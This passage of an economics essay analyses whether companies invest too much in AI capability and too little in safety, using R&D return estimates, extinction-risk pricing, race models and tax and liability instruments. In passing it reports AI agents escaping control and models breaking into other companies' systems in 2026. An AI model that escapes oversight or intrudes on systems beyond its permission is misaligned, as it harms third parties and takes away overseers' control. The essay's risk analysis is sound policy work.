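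This finding is about the total value of innovation, which can be a misleading guide to the value of the last dollar invested. Suppose an invention brings benefits of $5 billion a year for 20 years, and the inventor keeps 2 percent of the total, or $2 billion. If a rival would have invented the same thing three months later, the inventor's work added only $1.25 billion of benefits, which is less than the inventor earned. Frontier labs are often only months apart, so this is a serious possibility for AI.

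Jones and Summers avoid this problem by looking at the whole economy. They ask what would happen if the United States stopped innovating for a year and then carried on with the same projects. The country would save a year's spending on research and development (R&D), about 2.7 percent of GDP. But it would reach every later level of productivity a year late, so output would be 1.8 percent lower in each future year. Discounted at 5 percent a year, those losses add up to 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 percent of a year's GDP. Each dollar of R&D therefore produces 36 / 2.7, or about $13.30, in benefits.

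Using GDP for the whole economy has two advantages. Profits that one company takes from another cancel out, and failed projects count as costs. The main weakness is that the calculation credits R&D with all productivity growth, and right away. Jones and Summers test several corrections:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| R&D causes all growth, immediately | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
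| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include net private investment in buildings and equipment | $5.30 |
| Costs include all the added capital per person that growth requires | $4.00 |

If half of productivity growth also came from ideas that cost nothing to find or use, the last figure would fall to $2. Other corrections raise the figures. For example, counting the value of longer lives increases the first figure from $13.30 to between $15.80 and $31.90.

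These are averages, and companies choose how much to spend at the margin. Jones and Summers estimate that an additional dollar of R&D brings benefits of between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how quickly extra research runs into diminishing returns. In the lowest case, doubling the country's research would produce only 17 percent more innovation. These estimates leave out the capital needed to put new ideas to use. If the capital needed grows in proportion to the benefits, $3.70 of benefits requires about $0.65 of capital. Total spending is then $1.65, and each dollar of it brings a little over $2.

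*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured knowledge spillovers and business stealing separately, using data on US companies. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the work to 2015 with a sample of 1,985 companies. Both papers compared companies' patents to find which used similar technology, and their sales to find which competed for customers. A chip designer and a maker of medical scanners, for instance, might patent in the same fields without sharing any customers. Knowledge spillovers are then measured by how a company is affected by the research of others with similar technology, and business stealing by how it is affected by the research of its competitors.

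A company's productivity was about 2 percent higher when technologically similar companies did 10 percent more research. Its market value was just under 1 percent lower when its competitors did 10 percent more. To check that research was the cause, both studies used changes in tax incentives for R&D. These changes affect how much research companies do but are unrelated to the companies' prospects. With this method, Lucking and colleagues found a much smaller effect of knowledge spillovers on market value, but the effect on productivity, which matters for the social return, persisted.

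Their formulas convert these effects into returns on additional R&D, and the parts fit the sum above:

13.6% private return + 54.2% knowledge spillovers − 10.1% business stealing = 57.7% social return

So about three quarters of what a company gains from extra research comes at its rivals' expense. Even so, business stealing would have to be more than five times as large to cancel the knowledge spillovers. The 2013 study found a similar social return of 55 percent and a private return of 20.7 percent. These calculations are rough because they treat all companies as having the same sales, research and links to one another. But Jones and Summers, using a completely different method, also found that companies do too little ordinary research.

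### Does frontier AI resemble ordinary research?

Much AI spending goes to chips and data centres. A dollar spent on chips probably creates smaller spillovers than one spent on research, because everyone can use an idea at once, while a chip can do only one job at a time. Jones and Summers note that capital can still have a high social return if new ideas are useless without it. The estimates that include capital, which start at about $4 per dollar, are therefore a better guide to AI than the $13.30 estimate.

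The scale of investment is also unusual. The four largest technology companies plan capital spending this year equal to more than 2 percent of US GDP, close to the 2.7 percent the whole country has typically spent on R&D in all fields. Much of the companies' spending isn't research, but such a fast increase makes diminishing returns more likely.

Other evidence suggests that AI has larger spillovers than most research. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies generate lower social returns because they work in technological niches. Frontier labs, by contrast, build models that are useful in almost every industry. AI may also help people make discoveries in other fields, as computers did.

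Data from the current boom may not quickly show whether companies invest too much or too little in AI. For the decade around the dot-com boom, estimates based on companies' market value showed 48 percent larger knowledge spillovers and 38 percent weaker rivalry. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for companies that did a lot of research. Estimates based on 2026 stock prices could have the same problem.

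The most important difference between AI and the ordinary research in these studies is the harm term, which the studies largely leave out. Including harm also changes how we should count knowledge spillovers. When a rival copies a better battery, customers get cheaper batteries. Copying a method for training more capable AI also lowers prices, but it gives another developer a dangerous capability, so the spillover should be counted as both a benefit and a harm.

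### Profits taken from rivals

Jones and Summers illustrate business stealing with a company that finds a way to make a machine slightly more cheaply than its competitors. The company may take over the whole market and make a fortune, even though society saves very little. Something similar could happen in AI if most customers want the best model and switch whenever a better one appears. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh lists "winner-take-most dynamics" among the forces that push dangerous capability ahead of the defences against it.

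Suppose a lab can spend $5 billion to release a model three months before a rival releases an equally good one. Being first brings the lab $8 billion of profit, $7 billion of which would otherwise have gone to the rival. Customers gain another $1 billion from having the model sooner. After subtracting the $5 billion cost, the lab is $3 billion better off. Society gains 8 − 7 + 1 = $2 billion at the same cost, so it is $3 billion worse off.

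The labs may also duplicate one another's work. If four of them each spend $2 billion to develop much the same model, society pays $8 billion for what one could have produced for $2 billion. But a single lab facing no competition could charge more, and some customers who would have benefited from the model wouldn't buy it, so part of the duplicated spending isn't wasted.

Business stealing is the weakest of the main arguments that companies invest too much. In ordinary research, its effect is real but much smaller than that of knowledge spillovers, and nobody seems to have measured it for frontier AI. It might be unusually large when labs spend heavily to be first by a few months. Even then, a later lab may learn from the first one's success, so some of that spending also produces knowledge.

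### Costs to workers and neighbours

When a company replaces workers with AI, its savings may exceed the gain to society. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $55,000. The company saves $5,000 by switching. If the worker produces $60,000 of value in another job, society gains the same $5,000. If she can produce only $40,000 elsewhere, society loses $15,000, because it gives up $20,000 of her output to save $5,000.

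The size of this externality depends on how much less displaced workers produce in their next jobs. It is larger when their skills are useful in only one company or occupation, or when they are unemployed for a long time. It is close to zero when they can easily move to equally productive jobs. Payroll taxes can widen the gap between what a company saves by replacing a worker and what society saves, because the company counts the tax as part of the cost of an employee, but for society it is only a transfer to the government.

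*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) summarises a separate argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that companies ignore the consumer demand that disappears when they lay people off. If a laid-off worker used to spend $50,000 a year, her employer loses only the small part she spent on its own products, and other businesses lose the rest.

This describes one company's incentives well, but it doesn't show that total spending falls. The money saved on wages goes to owners, or to customers through lower prices, and they may spend it. Central banks can also cut interest rates to support demand. The argument is strongest if layoffs come quickly and the gains go to people who save most of their income.

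People who live near data centres may also pay for AI. According to Faivre and Cen, the power company AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A higher price alone is mostly a transfer from residents to electricity producers. But if a utility builds capacity for a data centre that then uses less power than expected, other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity. Ohio now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

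The same distinction applies to the complaint that labs train models on books and art without paying for them. Using a book that already exists transfers value from its author to the lab, which may be unfair but doesn't make society poorer. The loss to society comes later, if authors write fewer books because they expect to earn less.

These costs matter, but they would have to be very large to outweigh research spillovers, which are typically worth several dollars for each dollar spent. The risk of a catastrophe could outweigh them, because avoiding even a tiny increase in its probability is worth a great deal of money.

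### Putting a price on added extinction risk

Charles Jones values a life at $10 million. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an added extinction risk of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, costs about $340 billion. This estimate excludes people in other countries and future generations.

The $340 billion is the cost of whatever spending adds that risk. Comparing it with the value of the whole AI industry would be a mistake, as these invented figures in billions of dollars show:

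| Spending | Benefits | Added harm | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $300 billion | 1,500 | 300 | 300 | +900 |
| Next $100 billion | 250 | 340 | 100 | −190 |
| All $400 billion | 1,750 | 640 | 400 | +710 |

The industry is well worth having in this example, but the last $100 billion of investment does more harm than good. To argue for banning AI, someone has to show that the bottom row is negative, but to argue for slightly less investment, they only have to show that the row above it is. Conversely, a high total risk would be a poor reason to stop the next $100 billion if most of the danger came from the first $300 billion and people couldn't undo that spending.

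If $100 billion of AI investment brings the usual benefits of research, $4 for each dollar, the gain after costs is $300 billion. An added extinction risk of about 0.009 percentage points would cancel that gain. If companies spend $5 trillion on the way to the most dangerous systems, and the risk is spread evenly over that spending, a total risk of about 0.44 percent would cancel the gain from all of it.

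The median answers in the survey of AI researchers were 5 and 10 percent, both more than ten times 0.4 percent. People who accept those answers and think AI brings roughly the benefits of ordinary research should conclude that companies invest far too much in capability, while people who think the total risk is well below 0.4 percent should conclude that they invest too little. People therefore disagree about overinvestment mostly because they disagree about the risk.

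Two of these assumptions could easily be wrong. First, the spillovers from AI could be much larger than $4 per dollar, particularly if AI leads to medical breakthroughs. Lives saved have to be valued the same as lives lost, so investment that saved 34,000 American lives would also be worth $340 billion. Second, the last dollar invested may mostly affect when a danger arrives, rather than whether it does. If other labs would soon have built the same model anyway, one lab's spending adds only the risk that comes from building it sooner, with less time for safety work. The harm from one company's investment is then smaller than its share of the industry's total.

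### Why companies invest too little in safety

The same calculation applies to safety research, where the private return can be a tiny fraction of the social return. Suppose a $1 billion project would lower the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $34 billion to Americans. For a lab with 5,000 employees, the reduction in risk to their own lives is worth $500,000. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, protecting that value is worth another $10 million. A lab that cared only about its staff's lives and its shareholders' money would therefore turn the project down, even though the benefit to Americans is 34 times the cost.

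A lab could keep rivals from copying its safety method, but rival models would then stay as dangerous as before, and their failures could kill the lab's own staff and customers too. So a lab has some reason to give away a safety method it already has, but much less reason to pay to invent one.

Companies do have private reasons to invest in safety:

- **Customers** will pay for AI that follows instructions, keeps data private and doesn't delete their files. They have little reason to pay extra for a lower risk of extinction, since each customer gets the same protection whichever model he buys.
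- **Reputation** matters because a visible accident can cost a company sales and staff. But outsiders can't easily see how careful a lab was before an accident, and one lab's accident may lead people to distrust all the others.
- **Liability** makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. A lab worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, however, and after human extinction there would be no courts. Leigh adds that future generations can't sue, buy insurance or compensate anyone for protecting them.

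These reasons are strongest for frequent, visible faults that affect paying customers and weakest for rare disasters that would harm everyone. We should therefore expect companies to spend too little on preventing such disasters, even if they spend about the right amount on everyday reliability. A company could have a large total safety budget and still do far too little work on catastrophic risk.

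Some people who run or work for labs also care about humanity for its own sake, and may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. This makes the shortfall smaller, but it would eliminate it only if they gave strangers' lives nearly the same weight as their own and investors let them act on that concern.

### When the total and the split are both wrong

Because capability and safety have different spillovers, companies can get the total amount of AI investment wrong in one direction and the split between the two wrong in another. Suppose they spend $100 billion, of which $5 billion is for safety, and consider two possible social optimums:

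| | Capability | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies choose | $95 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion | 5% |
| Optimum if AI has large benefits and modest risks | $110 billion | $30 billion | $140 billion | 21% |
| Optimum if AI is more dangerous | $50 billion | $30 billion | $80 billion | 38% |

If AI has large benefits and modest risks, companies invest too little overall and spend too small a share on safety, so economists who want more AI research and people who want more safety research are both right. If AI is more dangerous, companies invest too much overall but still spend only a sixth of what they should on safety. The case for more safety spending therefore depends less on the size of the risk than the case for slower development does, as long as safety research works.

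Leigh makes a similar point when he says that the problem is the composition of innovation rather than innovation itself. But composition also affects how much capability investment is worthwhile. In the earlier arithmetic, $100 billion of AI investment brought a gain of $300 billion after costs. If it also added 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk, the harm of $340 billion would turn this gain into a loss of $40 billion. If better safety research had halved that risk, the harm would be $170 billion and the same investment would bring a net gain of $130 billion. Companies that neglect safety may therefore be investing too much in capability now, even if the same amount would be too little once AI was safer.

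## How competition distorts the split between speed and safety

Even a lab with no rivals would do too little to prevent catastrophes, and competition makes this worse. A lab that moves compute from capability research to safety may fall behind and lose most of its future profits to whichever lab finishes first.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect these chances, because those teams never finish.

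Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount improves its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

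s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners.

The formulas for this case and for better-informed teams give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
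|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

The risk falls as skill matters more (higher μ), because skimping on safety then gains a team little. More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

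Teams that know nothing are the safest. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. Less hostile teams (lower e) take fewer risks. When μ is 1 and the teams know nothing, halving e would reduce the risk from 50 percent to zero for two teams and from 80 to 60 percent for five.

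### Does another competitor raise the risk?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger fraction goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

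Suppose, for example, that each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. With two equal firms, one that goes 10 percent faster raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative increase of about a twentieth. With ten equal firms, the same speedup raises its chance from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative increase of nearly a tenth. If a firm's carelessness does harm only when it wins, extra speed becomes more worthwhile to the firm as the number of firms grows.

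More resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk depends on how many firms there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms below which firms expect to gain from AGI on average, and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. The effect reverses at the critical number, so extra resources must raise the risk when there are many.

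The likely reason is how much each firm has to lose. A firm that expects to profit from AGI has more to protect when extra resources bring that profit closer, so it has good reason to spend much of the increase on safety. In a crowded market, more resources for everyone bring an expected loss closer, so each firm has less to protect and more reason to spend the increase on trying to win. The same limit on compute could therefore make a crowded industry safer and an industry with two firms more dangerous.

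An earlier paper by one of the three economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. The results differ because in Polborn's model the least restrained developer endangers everyone, whether or not it wins. A reckless firm therefore has to weigh the full added risk against the full improvement in its chance of winning, which in the example above is 2.4 percentage points with two firms but only 0.9 with ten.

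Polborn's formula implies that two competitors are worse than three only if a firm would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning. That is plausible for extinction, but perhaps not for a company that counts only the loss of its business. Which side of the dispute is right also depends on the type of accident. If the main danger comes from the first AGI, more competitors probably raise the risk. If any lab could cause a catastrophe during training, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests, Polborn's assumption fits better. But his model doesn't consider that an accident may be more likely when more labs run dangerous experiments.

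### The race for leadership and the danger each lab ignores

Gan distinguishes two reasons why his three competing labs go too fast. The first is the hazard externality, which arises because a lab that slows down bears the full loss from its delay but shares the benefit of lower risk with the other two. The second is the contest for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent.

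A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough cumulative hazard. If one rule set the same speed for all three labs to maximise their joint value, each month of delay would have to remove 0.0025 of hazard to make up for receiving profits later. Labs that choose separately need three times that, 0.0075, because each considers only a third of the reduction. The contest adds 0.075, so racing labs refuse any delay that removes less than about 0.083 a month.

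Removing one reason at a time gives these results, with safety research fixed at 5 percent of compute:

| | Share of compute for capability research | Months to the endpoint | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Ending the contest first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, so the contest seems to explain almost all of the gap. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the contest explains only 39 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much of it for any given commercial advantage. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

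Increasing the number of labs from two to four would also raise the share of compute they put into capability research from 11 to 95 percent, and the risk they face from 53 to 81 percent.

A rule on safety spending lowers risk much less than a rule on speed. With 25 percent of every lab's compute in safety research, the risk is 53.6 percent if the labs choose their own speed and 4.1 percent if a common rule sets it. The White House Accord lets the labs choose their speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits might make labs more careful, but a lab that passes them still gains as much as before from arriving a month early.

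If labs shared all their findings, the race would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Each advance in capability would be published immediately and move every lab forward equally, so no lab could get ahead and they would have nothing to race for. Each lab would also receive the same share of the benefits of its research as of the danger, which would remove the hazard externality. The labs would slow down because inventors have less incentive to do research that rivals can copy, an effect that economists normally worry leads to too little research.

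Real open-source releases are much less complete. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that keeps its best methods private still has a reason to race on those methods. Gan does not account for foreign rivals reading the published findings too. The result shows how secrecy supports a race, but it is a poor argument for publishing dangerous methods.

### How much the assumptions decide

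Gan assumes that competing labs put half their compute into capability research, and then chooses the strength of the contest that makes this their best choice. The 18 months they take therefore comes from this assumption and isn't a prediction. He attributes to the contest whatever the other motives can't explain, so its large role follows partly from this method. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would take 29 months and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as decisive, they would take under 15 months and the risk would be 81 percent.

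No level of competition can account for the assumed speed if development at full speed takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12 percent. In those cases, delay would reduce the risk too little to hold labs to that speed even without competition. When the risk at full speed is 25 percent, competition explains 44 percent of the gap on average, instead of 65 percent.

The common rule in the table is also close to a pause. Capability research gets only 0.06 percent of compute, but compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months this share is larger than the lab's entire original pool. A common rule that could delay development by only 12 months would leave a risk of 47 percent. The rule in the table maximises the labs' joint value. It doesn't count what customers lose by waiting or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the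 best pace for society. The direction of Gan's results is more believable than the size of the gap.

### When rivals slow down without a government

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But companies can sometimes restrain each other without one, because a company that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't cooperate.

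*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, which risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can either race or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up.

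When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan) and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In that middle range, an industry may need a credible signal that everyone will slow down more than it needs penalties.

Suppose advancing together at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Pacing then lowers the firms' profit growth by 5 percentage points. If the hazard beyond the safety limit is constant, they do better by pacing together only when it exceeds 5 percent a year. Jones's formula implies that the average American would accept a risk of only about 0.8 percent a year for 5 percentage points of extra growth. Companies might therefore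 eventually restrain themselves, but only at a level of danger several times higher than most people would accept.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because the firms give up less growth. If safety knowledge advanced at 80 percent of full speed in the example, the firms would prefer pacing at any hazard above 2 percent a year. In Gan's model, better safety research instead makes the labs speed up. The results differ partly because Gan's labs choose a fixed share of compute for capability research, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time.

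Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm can keep a new model secret for six months, it can race at full speed while its rival advances at half speed, and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before the rival finds out. A longer delay allows a larger lead and makes cheating more tempting. When firms can respond to each other, information lets them punish cheating and reward restraint. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, but the teams in their analysis choose their safety level only once. Transparency about unreleased models is therefore probably more useful than their result suggests.

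In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, so firms can't punish a cheat by starting again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they always stop before the technology has gone too far. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. Faster monitoring isn't always better in that case, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Both papers consider only two firms, and neither lets the firms pay for faster safety progress.

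### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is much more pessimistic, and finds that even an enormous danger may not slow a race. Suppose that deploying AGI carries a 20 percent risk of a disaster in which each rival would lose 100, and that the first to deploy it safely gains 20. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4 on average. But if the rival will deploy anyway, waiting is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20, because a disaster would also hurt whoever waited. So each races, although both would be better off if neither did.

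Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the competitors' choice, because deploying first is then worth −184 and waiting is worth −200, so the difference is still 16. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational competitors deploy AGI at an expected loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because the social value of deployment falls while the competitors' choice stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for markets above the critical size.

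This argument assumes that the rival will deploy whatever happens. But waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, which would leave both with 0. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of persuading the rival is above 80 percent for the smaller disaster, or above 8 percent for the larger one. The size of a disaster therefore matters a great deal once competitors can influence each other, which is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down when the danger is high.

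Tan expects that smaller disasters won't slow the race either, since the prize for winning remains. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models broke into other companies' systems, which doesn't fit this prediction well. But the pauses were short, and a company that stops for a few weeks to repair its safeguards may still be racing. The pauses are therefore better evidence that accidents have some effect than that the race won't resume.

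### Can competition reward safety?

In most of these models, making AI safer slows a lab down and never attracts customers. By contrast, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that competition will bring considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accidents. Where customers value reliability, a lab may have to improve it to keep up with its competitors.

The same paper argues that companies neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading labs have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition could therefore improve everyday reliability while making that neglect worse.

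### What one company's restraint achieves

If one lab slows down alone, its rivals may take its place. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a version of this argument about countries. In a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), he writes that the race will put the free world's survival at stake. In another passage, which appears in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he doubts a treaty because each side could break out of it too easily when a few months' lead might be decisive.

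Whether restraint backfires in this way depends on how much it lowers the careful developer's chance of winning. Suppose the careful developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and its reckless rival has a 30 percent chance if it wins instead. If the careful developer has an 80 percent chance of winning, the total risk is 14 percent. Now suppose that slowing down halves the careful developer's own risk to 5 percent. If its chance of winning falls to 70 percent, the total risk falls to 12.5 percent, but if its chance falls to 50 percent, the total risk rises to 17.5 percent. Someone who also thinks that the rival would misuse a safe AI should accept a smaller drop in the careful developer's chance of winning.

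Polborn recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton faced an extreme version of this choice during the Second World War. Some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton's first reaction was that a Nazi victory would be better than any chance of ending humanity. He later decided to continue if the chance was below about three in a million. The danger from a worse actor can justify some added risk, but only up to a limit.

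The models disagree about how rivals respond to restraint. Under the main assumptions of Gan's model, rivals don't respond when a lab slows down slightly from the racing pace. They would speed up if the prize for leadership were smaller and slow down if it were larger. If a lab adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. If they didn't react, his formulas imply that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent, and the careful lab's chance of winning from 33 to about 1 percent. Few investors would accept that. If all three labs adopted the common rule's pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

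UChicago Harris reports a more encouraging result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company can convince its competitors that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, those competitors should slow down too, and all the companies may be better off. A company that can drop this commitment whenever a rival catches up will struggle to convince anyone. Anthropic's policy of no longer pausing when it lacks a significant lead is understandable in a race, but it gives rivals less reason to slow down.

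The strongest objection to the argument about worse actors is that racing may make opponents more likely to race. *Against racing to AGI* makes this objection and also argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning. A visible offer to slow down together could reduce both sides' risk if the other side is racing mainly because it fears being left behind, but it would achieve little if the other side would race regardless.

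A leading lab can start slowing down before it knows whether its rivals will do the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows how far ahead it is can use that lead for safety work and still win. A lab that is six months ahead could use some of that time for safety work, watch what its rivals do, and slow down further only if they slow down too. This works much less well for a lab that is only a few weeks ahead, or one that can't tell how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are.

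## Taxes, subsidies, liability and limits: matching instruments to the two levers

In 1952 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the rule that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. Filling a bath at a chosen speed and temperature takes two taps for the same reason. If companies develop AI too fast and also invest too little in safety, a single tax or subsidy will usually correct only one of the two problems.

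Climate policy has a similar structure. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, 2012) pairs a carbon tax with subsidies for research into clean technology. The tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do. The subsidy is needed because researchers tend to keep improving whichever technology is already ahead, even if it is the dirty one. A carbon tax high enough to redirect research by itself would cost the economy more than a lower tax combined with a subsidy. The equivalent for AI is a charge or limit on development, combined with public money for safety research.

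### Taxing speed

In the earlier example of speed and care, each unit of speed does harm of 60 to other people, or 20 if the developer spends 30 on care. Economists call a tax equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920. A flat tax of 60 per unit of speed looks like one, because 60 is the harm that a careless developer does. But the developer owes the same tax whether or not it takes care, so it saves the 30. Several policies give these results:

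| Policy | What the developer chooses | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | Speed 3, no care | −5 |
| Tax of 60 per unit of speed | Speed 1 or 2, no care | 40 |
| Required care | Speed 3 with care | 85 |
| Required care and a tax of 20 per unit | Speed 2 with care | 90 |
| Full liability for harm | Speed 2 with care | 90 |

The tax doesn't have to be exact. When care is required, any tax between 15 and 60 per unit makes speed 2 the developer's best choice. The range is this wide partly because the example has only three speeds, and a real developer would adjust more finely.

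Full liability reaches the optimum with one instrument because each lab pays according to the harm it does, which depends on both its speed and its safety spending. A ceiling on each lab's risk has the same advantage. But even with full liability, a subsidy is still needed for safety research that also reduces the harm done by other labs. Suppose research costing 30 would reduce the harm done by each of three labs by 20. Total harm would fall by 60, but a lab that pays only for its own harm would save 20, so it would turn the project down.

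A government could also limit speed directly instead of taxing it. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman found that the better choice between taxes and limits depends on how steeply costs and benefits change when the regulator gets something wrong. Suppose speed 3 is worth 200 to the developer instead of 175. With care required and a tax of 20, the developer moves to speed 3, which is now also the best choice for society, while a limit of 2 would lose 20 of value. But suppose the harm at speed 3 is also 300 instead of 60, because a dangerous capability appears there. The same tax then gives a net value of −130, while the limit keeps it at 90. If the danger from AI rises suddenly at certain capability levels, limits are safer than taxes.

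### Taxing chips to pay for safety research

Charles Jones has asked whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax seems to move both levers. The four largest US technology companies plan about $730 billion of capital spending in 2026. If that spending didn't fall, a tax of about 14 percent on all of it would raise the $100 billion a year that Jones proposes for safety.

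The same tax would hardly slow development. A lab with a fixed budget could buy about 12 percent less compute. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the lab would reach each level of compute about five weeks later than it would without the tax. Five weeks may be an overestimate while chips are scarce, because the tax would then mostly reduce the seller's profit or raise the buyer's cost, and the same number of chips would still reach the labs.

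So the tax rate that pays for the right amount of safety research is unlikely to also produce the right pace of development. A government could pay for the research out of general revenue and set the chip tax, or a limit, separately.

Whether dearer compute makes AI safer at all depends on how labs use it. In their model of labs that divide compute between safety and performance, Jensen and colleagues find a simple condition for identical competitors. Let α be the percentage by which safety improves with 1 percent more safety compute, β the percentage by which performance improves with 1 percent more performance compute, and θ the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. Dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

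θ > α / β

In the earlier example, where safety and performance both grew with the square root of compute, the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, a price rise that cuts all compute equally makes a disaster less likely, because the less powerful system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it makes a disaster more likely, because the cut in safety work raises the risk more than the weaker system lowers it. Jensen and colleagues checked the condition by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so both the direction and the size of the effect are uncertain.

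Subsidising compute for a favoured lab is no more reliable. Jensen and colleagues find that when safety becomes much harder as performance rises, helping the leading lab does less damage than helping one that is behind, because a closer race makes both cut corners. But if the trade-off between safety and performance is steep enough, giving no subsidy is better than either, unless the subsidy is so large that rivals effectively drop out. Subsidising the lab that worries less about disasters can even be better than subsidising the cautious one, because whichever lab falls behind may skimp on safety to keep up, and the cautious lab will skimp less.

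### What to tax, and who ends up paying

A tax needs something that officials can measure. Faivre and Cen compare several possibilities, which affect a lab's use of compute in different ways:

| What the government taxes | What the tax discourages | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of AI models | Serving customers | Develop and use AI internally |
| Purchases of data-centre compute | Every use of rented compute | Build its own data centres |
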